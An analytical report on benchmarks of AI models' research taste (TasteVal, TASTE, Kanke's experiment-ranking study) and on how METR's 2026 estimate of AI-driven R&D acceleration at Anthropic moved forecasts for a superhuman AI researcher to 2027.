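Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per problem. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives each model's final score on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. This score is not adjusted for how much compute the model used.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
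| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one problem to the next.

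The trend is less uncertain than the individual results because an unusual problem tends to affect all the models' results in the same way. The compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Leaving out the two newest models hardly changes the 3.0-month estimate, but the faster trend covers only about nine months.

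The baseline favours the humans because it uses the best of about three experts on each problem, while a model's result is an average over its attempts. In Lifland's December 2025 figures, each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, so the best of three randomly chosen researchers has about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. If the 24 experts were typical of a leading company's staff, Opus 5.5 would have about 3.3 times the taste of that company's median researcher, close to the 3.7 or 4 that Lifland assigns to the best. But nobody knows how these experts would rank at such a company, and a leading company's most important experiments are much larger than anything in TasteVal.

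The multiplier also depends on how long a model thinks. Opus 5 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This seemed to raise its efficiency by a further factor of about 1.4, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain. The model began to write down numerical predictions before experiments and to set conditions for abandoning them. A TasteVal score therefore reflects both the model and how much it thinks. This fits the forecast's idea that a large AI workforce can improve taste by putting more thought into each choice.

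Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, although it costs money. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most about $100 paid for the H100 and most of the rest paid for the AI models involved. In experiments that use thousands of chips, the same amount of thinking would add very little to the bill. The experts' attempts cost $9,123 on average, about 30 times as much as Opus 5.5's.

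The models probably benefit from scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes and is a reliable guide to success. Researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function in four of the tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

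Without the scoring function, the models built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected in the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data were often a poor predictor of the real score. The experts had the scoring function throughout, so 0.54 understates how Opus 5 would compare with people who also lacked it.

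The transcripts also show a weakness in how Fable 5.1 interpreted results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

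Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model judge how original 540 of the models' submissions were. It classified each one as tuned (an existing recipe with adjusted settings), composed (a new combination of known parts), modified (a known part with a structural change) or invented (at least one new part). None counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Better results mostly came from new combinations of known methods.

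The human submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts invented nothing either. The result may therefore reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours on one chip more than a limit of AI models. It still limits what TasteVal can show about much higher levels of taste, which in Lifland's sampling model depend on rare, very valuable experiments. Some of those experiments may require a really new idea.

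### Why efficiency sped up and final scores didn't

Final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no statistically significant change in that rate. This seems hard to reconcile with a compute multiplier that suddenly began to double every three months.

Extra compute has diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.15 to the expert's score. A model twice as efficient as the expert would finish where the expert would be after 80 hours, with a score of 1.15, and a model four times as efficient would finish at 1.30. Reaching a score of 2 would take nearly seven doublings, or about 100 times the expert's efficiency.

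The results fit this picture well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier doubled about 3.2 times and the final score rose by 0.48. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier doubled about 3 times and the score rose by 0.44. The score rose by about 0.15 per doubling in both periods.

Final scores sped up when measured in points. The rise from 0.22 to 0.70 took 30 months, and the rise from 0.70 to 1.14 took about nine. The speed-up disappears when growth is measured in percentages, because the first rise more than tripled the score and the second increased it by only 63%. December 2025 was also the most likely date for a change in the percentage trend, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

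The right measure depends on what a company can do with the compute it saves. If it has many problems of similar value, a researcher who solves each one in half the time can move on to the next, and progress doubles. If everything depends on one problem, the same researcher may improve the final result by only 15%. The takeoff forecast and the AI Futures Model both multiply progress by taste, so the compute multiplier is the right measure for them as long as companies don't run out of valuable problems.

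### Putting the measurement into the forecasts

The AI Futures Model needs to know how quickly taste rises with general capability, not with time. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since GPT-5.2 it has doubled every 4.6 points. They put this figure into the model, kept Kokotajlo's other August 2026 parameters, and ran 10,000 simulations:

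| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With the TasteVal slope |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rises so much because Kokotajlo's slope was already close to the threshold. With the median values used earlier for β and compute growth, Kokotajlo's m is about 0.38 and the threshold is 0.315. A doubling every 4.6 points raises m to about 0.64. Each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would then take about 70% as long as the one before, roughly the acceleration in the original takeoff forecast.

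The measurement is too uncertain to show that Kokotajlo's slope of 8 points per doubling was wrong, because its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8. At 8.8 points per doubling, m would be about 0.33, barely above the threshold. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points. At that rate, m would be about 0.19, and progress driven by taste alone would slow down sharply.

Jaffe and Sherburn call the exercise a naive extrapolation, and it depends on large assumptions. One is that the growth rate since December 2025 will continue until superintelligence, well beyond the range in which anyone has measured taste. Another is that taste grows as quickly in a leading company's research as it does on small problems with one chip. A large company runs many experiments in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn expect efficiency to be growing faster there. But progress on the benchmark has come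 from tuning and recombining known methods, so it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

The most important assumption is that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problem to work on, improve equally fast. Jaffe and Sherburn say that if these parts improve more slowly, their results are upper bounds. Whether that is right depends on how the parts combine. If taste is the product of problem choice and experimental skill, it still doubles every 4.6 points even if problem choice doesn't improve at all. If taste is more like an average of the two on a logarithmic scale, it would double every 9.2 points without any improvement in problem choice, which puts m almost exactly at the threshold. If the weaker skill limits taste, better experimental skill would eventually stop raising it.

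Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, which models when AI could keep algorithmic progress accelerating by itself. In that model, research effort must grow by at least 0.154 (in natural logarithms) for each point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated growth of only about 0.09, but they left out research taste. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experiment compute more productive by ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point. If AI directed all experiments and no research money went to humans, this would be enough for most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, it would be enough only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

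### Tests that rely on judgement

Each TasteVal problem has a right answer, because better experiments lead to a higher score on unseen data. A choice between two research proposals usually has no such answer, so other tests have used people's preferences, citations or the opinions of AI models instead.

Tests of research taste in AI models use different standards to judge it. Anthropic's *TASTE* uses the preferences of ten AI safety researchers. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compares models' choices with the next steps that papers' authors recommended. In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), AI models propose experiments, which are all run, and other AI models judge their value. TastyBench (December 2025) uses later citations.

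| Test | What counts as the right answer | AI models | Guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* | The proposal a safety researcher preferred after discussion | 60% (best model) | 50% | 77% |
| Trehan and Chopra | The next step recommended by a paper's authors, chosen in both orders | 67.5% (best model) | 25% | 61% when shown one order, where guessing gives 50% |
| Kanke | The experiment AI auditors valued most out of five | 38% (six models together) | 20% | Not measured |
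| TastyBench | The paper that gained citations fastest | Little success | – | Not measured |

TastyBench ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Models read descriptions of two papers' central ideas, without the results, and chose which project to pursue. The leading models of late 2025 were about equally bad at this. Tong and colleagues later trained models to predict citations well, so the poor performance was partly due to a lack of training.

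Anthropic's test shows how hard it is to get a reliable standard from experts. The researchers compared proposals written by an AI model, and at first they agreed only 53% of the time. Anthropic then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. It kept only the comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, on which Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. A stricter check used only the 50 of these pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, and found 83% agreement.

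The 77% therefore applies to pairs of proposals on which researchers are unusually likely to agree. It also comes from people who had first talked to a colleague. When a commenter pointed this out in the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter thought that about ten minutes per proposal was too little time for the researchers to form a considered opinion, and that the models had also done too little thinking.

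A perfect judge would not score 100% on this test, because some of the researchers' preferences are presumably wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and researchers make independent mistakes equally often. An agreement rate of 77% then means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, which is also what a perfect judge would score. On the same assumptions, the best model, Fable 5, would be right about 64% of the time. Most of the other models scored close to chance.

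Part of Fable 5's difficulty seems to be a bias that has little to do with research. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. For the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question, its overall score of 60% implies that it was right only about a quarter of the time, much worse than guessing. Anthropic found that models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more closely, although the instructions said not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

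Anthropic also analysed recordings of the researchers' discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 23% they had different expectations about what would work. In another 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Running the experiments could settle a disagreement about what works, but not one about how much novelty should count. An AI that predicted these preferences perfectly would be useful to the researchers but might not make faster progress per unit of compute.

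Trehan and Chopra's standard is weaker still. Their test has 80 choices drawn from 19 machine-learning papers, each between a next step that the paper's authors recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. They don't treat the recommended step as the correct answer, and their results support that decision. In a small pilot, ten people picked the recommended step in only 61% of their answers. The eight models picked it in 54% to 76% of cases, counting half of their inconsistent choices as agreement. This comparison is rough because the people saw only 23 of the 80 pairs. Picking the option whose wording was more similar to the paper would have matched the authors 80% of the time, better than any of the models. A test that rewards such a rule can show which directions models prefer, but not whether they have good taste.

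### Running the experiments nobody chose

Kanke had six leading models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would succeed by a standard the model had set, and ranked them. A separate AI then attempted all of the experiments, using one GPU for at most 45 minutes each. These included the low-ranked ones, which a company would normally reject and never run.

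The models proposed 415 experiments. Two AI judges checked beforehand whether each one was new, and three AI auditors later judged whether it was sound and valuable. Of the 415, 194 were judged new, sound and valuable, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models could produce many worthwhile experiments, but they were not clearly good at telling which were best. A model's top choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first did about as well (the difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15). In nearly half of the cases, the two were the same experiment.

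The predictions were better than always guessing the average success rate. However, Kanke found no measurable advantage for a model that had read the code and searched the literature over a fresh copy that saw only the paper and the five descriptions.

These results also have no human baseline. The auditors judged the experiments after seeing the outcomes, and two of the three auditors were among the six models being tested. The ranking had no consequences because every experiment would run, and the models knew this. A model with a limited budget might rank the experiments more carefully.

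Poor research choices can do more harm in longer projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly abandoned these after tests on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the agents seem to have struggled more with testing and interpreting ideas than with coming up with them.

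### Whether the tests measure the same thing

A model that does well on one of these tests can do poorly on another, which suggests that taste is not one quantity. Opus 5 was slightly ahead of the best experts on TasteVal but close to guessing on *TASTE*. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 had the highest multipliers on TasteVal, yet in Kanke's study they rarely proposed experiments that were both beyond the paper and not obvious. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of such experiments, but Kanke's AI reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the experiments of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Which model has the best taste therefore depends on whether a company wants efficient progress on a given problem, unusual ideas, or small experiments that lead to larger ones.

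The skills also seem to improve at different speeds. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Their errors had shrunk gradually since GPT-4 Turbo, and on the fitted trend models won't close 90% of the gap until October 2030. Over the last nine months of the same period, the compute multiplier rose eightfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested predicting results as one way to train taste, but models have evidently become much more efficient researchers without getting comparably better at it.

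Some of this disagreement may come from the tests. *TASTE* has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. A researcher's preference may also be wrong. But TasteVal's own results show a similar split, since Fable 5.1 outscored the experts on average despite its weakness in interpreting results.

The compute multiplier is a reasonable measure of taste for problems with a clear score, and it uses the same unit as the forecasts. None of the tests measures how much progress problem choice produces, so that needs a separate estimate. Until then, the 88% is better read as the result if all of taste behaved like its most measurable part. Kanke suggests a study that could supply some of the missing evidence, in which AI agents and human researchers would each divide a fixed budget among their own experiments.

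## The forecast against the pace of AI research in 2026

How fast a company improves its models depends on every part of research taste, including the choice of problems, which TasteVal leaves out. It also depends on coding, compute and much else. METR estimated this speed for one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027.

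### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

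The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on that index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

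Much of the case for a lasting change comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

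METR gives reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index focuses on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact, and some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

Outsiders can't assess most of this themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

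The redactions don't seem to have pushed METR towards Anthropic's public account. METR also reviewed the company's August risk report and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### From METR's estimate to the scenario's multipliers

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same number, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

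AI 2027's progress multiplier counts only algorithmic progress, which is about half of normal progress, so a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is equivalent to a multiplier of 2 × 1.7 − 1 = 2.4.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 2 shortly before January 2027. It reaches 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March. The table converts METR's central estimate and both ends of its range, attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI in each case.

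| Overall pace | Part due to AI | Multiplier on algorithms | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.4 | About December 2026 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 3.8 | About March 2027 |

By this conversion, Anthropic was a month or two ahead of the scenario in October 2026. Lifland and colleagues put the lead at five months. The delay between finding an algorithm and finishing a model that uses it could explain the difference. If the autumn's models reflect methods that researchers found in early summer, Anthropic had a multiplier of 2.4 by early summer, about five months before OpenBrain reaches it in the scenario.

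METR's range matters more than the choice of conversion. At the low end, Anthropic would be more than half a year behind the scenario.

The central estimate still greatly surprised the forecasters. Kokotajlo's August 2026 model, the team's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to TheZvi.

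### Extrapolating research taste

Lifland and colleagues then asked when AI would reach the SAR threshold. One of their methods is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that extrapolates taste in a straight line:

1. Estimate the AI's taste in September 2026 on the scale of human researchers.
2. Raise it at a constant rate that matches the recent pace of AI progress, ignoring any further acceleration from automation.
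3. Find the date on which it reaches the level a SAR needs.

The result is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

Lifland's August parameters show how the arithmetic can produce such a date. His slope for taste was 2.3 standard deviations per year at the earlier pace of progress, so twice the pace gives 4.6. If a SAR needs the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the threshold is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. An AI that starts at the 25th percentile, 0.7 below the median, has to gain 3.8. This takes

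3.8 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.82 years,

or about ten months from September 2026, which is July 2027. Other combinations of starting level and rate would give the same month.

The next table varies the starting level and the pace, keeping Lifland's slope and the same threshold.

| Taste in September 2026, as a percentile of researchers | 1.3 times the earlier pace | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | March 2028 | August 2027 | May 2027 |
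| 25th | December 2027 | July 2027 | April 2027 |
| 50th | September 2027 | May 2027 | February 2027 |

At twice the earlier pace, raising the starting level from the 10th percentile to the median brings the SAR forward by about three months. For an AI that starts at the 25th percentile, the SAR date varies by eight or nine months across the range of paces that METR considers unsurprising. A better estimate of how fast taste is rising would therefore narrow this forecast more than better benchmarks of current taste would.

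### The filtered model and the other methods

Lifland and colleagues also ran the full AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in these simulations is February 2027, at least five months earlier than in the simple extrapolation. The AI usually starts with more taste than in the extrapolation, and in the median case its taste equals a median researcher's. Automation also keeps speeding up research.

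Because the acceleration was so unlikely under the August parameters, a simulation usually reaches 1.7 in time to pass the filter only if several of its parameters favour fast progress. Those parameters then take it quickly on to a SAR. Filtering is the right way to update if the model is sound and only its parameters were uncertain. If the model omits something that has sped up Anthropic's research, the filter will select simulations whose parameters make up for the omission, perhaps with values for research taste that are too high.

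A second condition reduces this problem a little. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the SAR arrived later. In most simulations that matched only the November figure, the acceleration had risen even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

| Method | What it uses | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
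| Research taste | The recent rate of gain in taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per index point | How fast the gain in speed from each point of capability is growing | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | The assumption that software progress alone can keep accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
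| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much more productive AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The third method gives two dates for the SAR, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If it was hardly helping, the whole speed-up is recent and the SAR comes in July 2027. If staff's own reports are accurate, the speed-up was more gradual and the SAR comes in December.

Apart from Davidson's model, the methods that don't use taste mostly give dates in late 2027 or 2028. They are a useful check because they don't require guessing the percentile of an AI's taste. But most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and an error in those data, or a temporary burst of progress there, could move several of the dates together. The labour method also has biases in both directions, since people may exaggerate their own gains, while an exponential curve may understate how sharply productivity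 rises as AI approaches full automation.

After also considering other evidence, all the forecasters expected a SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### Why the model was wrong

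Lifland and colleagues considered changes to their model's parameter values and to its structure, but reached no strong conclusion about which would explain the miss. They describe this analysis as highly preliminary.

One possible source of error is the December 2025 revision, in which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lowered the speed-ups forecast for the period before coding is fully automated. METR's assessment covers this stage, when people still direct the research and AI helps them. If METR's central estimate is right, the revision probably lowered the speed-ups too much.

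The explanation affects how close a SAR is likely to be. If AI coding has increased experiment throughput more than the model expected, Anthropic could be moving fast now and still have to wait for better taste before it reaches a SAR. If AI taste was higher than expected, the SAR is closer. If METR's estimate is too high, the model may have been less wrong than it seems.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Those models first appeared in 2024, so they can't alone explain a change after October 2025. But they show that a new training method can speed up progress without any improvement in AI's ability to choose experiments.

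### How much of the acceleration is taste

METR's central estimate implies that taste multiplied by experiment throughput has risen about 2.4-fold, and many combinations of the two could produce that rise. The next table takes the effect of AI taste on a whole company's taste from the December 2025 model. The last column again assumes that taste rises by 4.6 standard deviations a year.

| AI's taste, as a percentile of researchers | Gain in the company's taste | Gain in throughput needed | Months to a SAR |
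|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 1.04 times | 2.3 times | 10 |
| 50th | 1.12 times | 2.1 times | 8 |
| 90th | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 5 |

The company is now equally fast in all three rows. Even in the middle row, where taste is at the level of the median filtered simulation, almost all the acceleration comes from running more experiments. Coding alone could produce a gain of 2.3, since most of the forecasters' very wide range for unlimited coding labour is above that.

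Reports from Anthropic's staff are consistent with a speed-up that depends little on research taste. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the economists' formula for labour and compute, with ρ at −0.2 and compute fixed, 12 times as much labour makes algorithmic progress about three times as fast. Overall progress would then double even if researchers got no better at choosing experiments. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

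Even the contribution of coding is hard to isolate. In a July note, METR (2026) gave two possible explanations for why Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster while extra code was worth little, so researchers spent the time they saved on other bottlenecks. Or AI might have made coding only moderately faster while extra code was so valuable that researchers chose to write far more of it. A further improvement in coding would help much more in the second case.

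The taste extrapolation also assumes that improvement in taste has sped up along with improvement on well-specified tasks. If taste were still rising at 2.3 standard deviations a year, an AI with a median researcher's taste in September 2026 would reach the threshold in January 2028, and one at the 25th percentile in May 2028. TasteVal's recent doubling time of three months implies a rise of about 6 standard deviations a year. This supports the faster rate, but only for problems with a clear score.

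### Who chooses the experiments

Data on who directs research inside AI companies would help separate the effect of taste from that of throughput. If people still make the important choices, most of the acceleration probably comes from carrying them out faster. METR learned at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

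Anthropic's own figures suggest a larger role. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, in TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But Claude can lead a task without having decided that it was worth doing. A count of tasks can also give a minor bug fix the same weight as the design of a training run on thousands of chips. Even where Claude chooses the experiments, the company's taste improves only if Claude chooses better than the person it replaced.

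Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This agrees with the late-2027 date that Lifland and colleagues get from automation levels, but both extrapolations use Anthropic's data. Both also assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Companies hand over the easiest decisions first, and deciding which large experiments to run is likely to be among the last.

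Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that AI completes at these companies are much shorter than the forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario.

Naam's argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it doesn't directly contradict METR. A company can also double its pace with AI that handles only short tasks, if people break the research into suitable pieces and decide what to do with the results. But then the people are supplying much of the taste, and the company could be a long way from a SAR. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

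### Whether a SAR in 2027 is likely

TheZvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. The past data are noisy, and a small change in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can move the date a lot. TheZvi also thinks METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, so people who changed their forecasts dramatically should have done so earlier.

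The last point is a criticism of the old forecasts more than of the new ones, since a late correction can still be right. The objection about noise is stronger. Across METR's range, the simple taste extrapolation gives dates from April to December 2027 for an AI that starts at the 25th percentile, before allowing for error in the slope or the threshold. Those dates all fall within 2027, so noise in the pace alone doesn't make a later date likely. The more important doubt is whether taste is rising as fast as the index. A slower rise would put the SAR in 2028 even if METR is right about Anthropic's overall pace. TheZvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.
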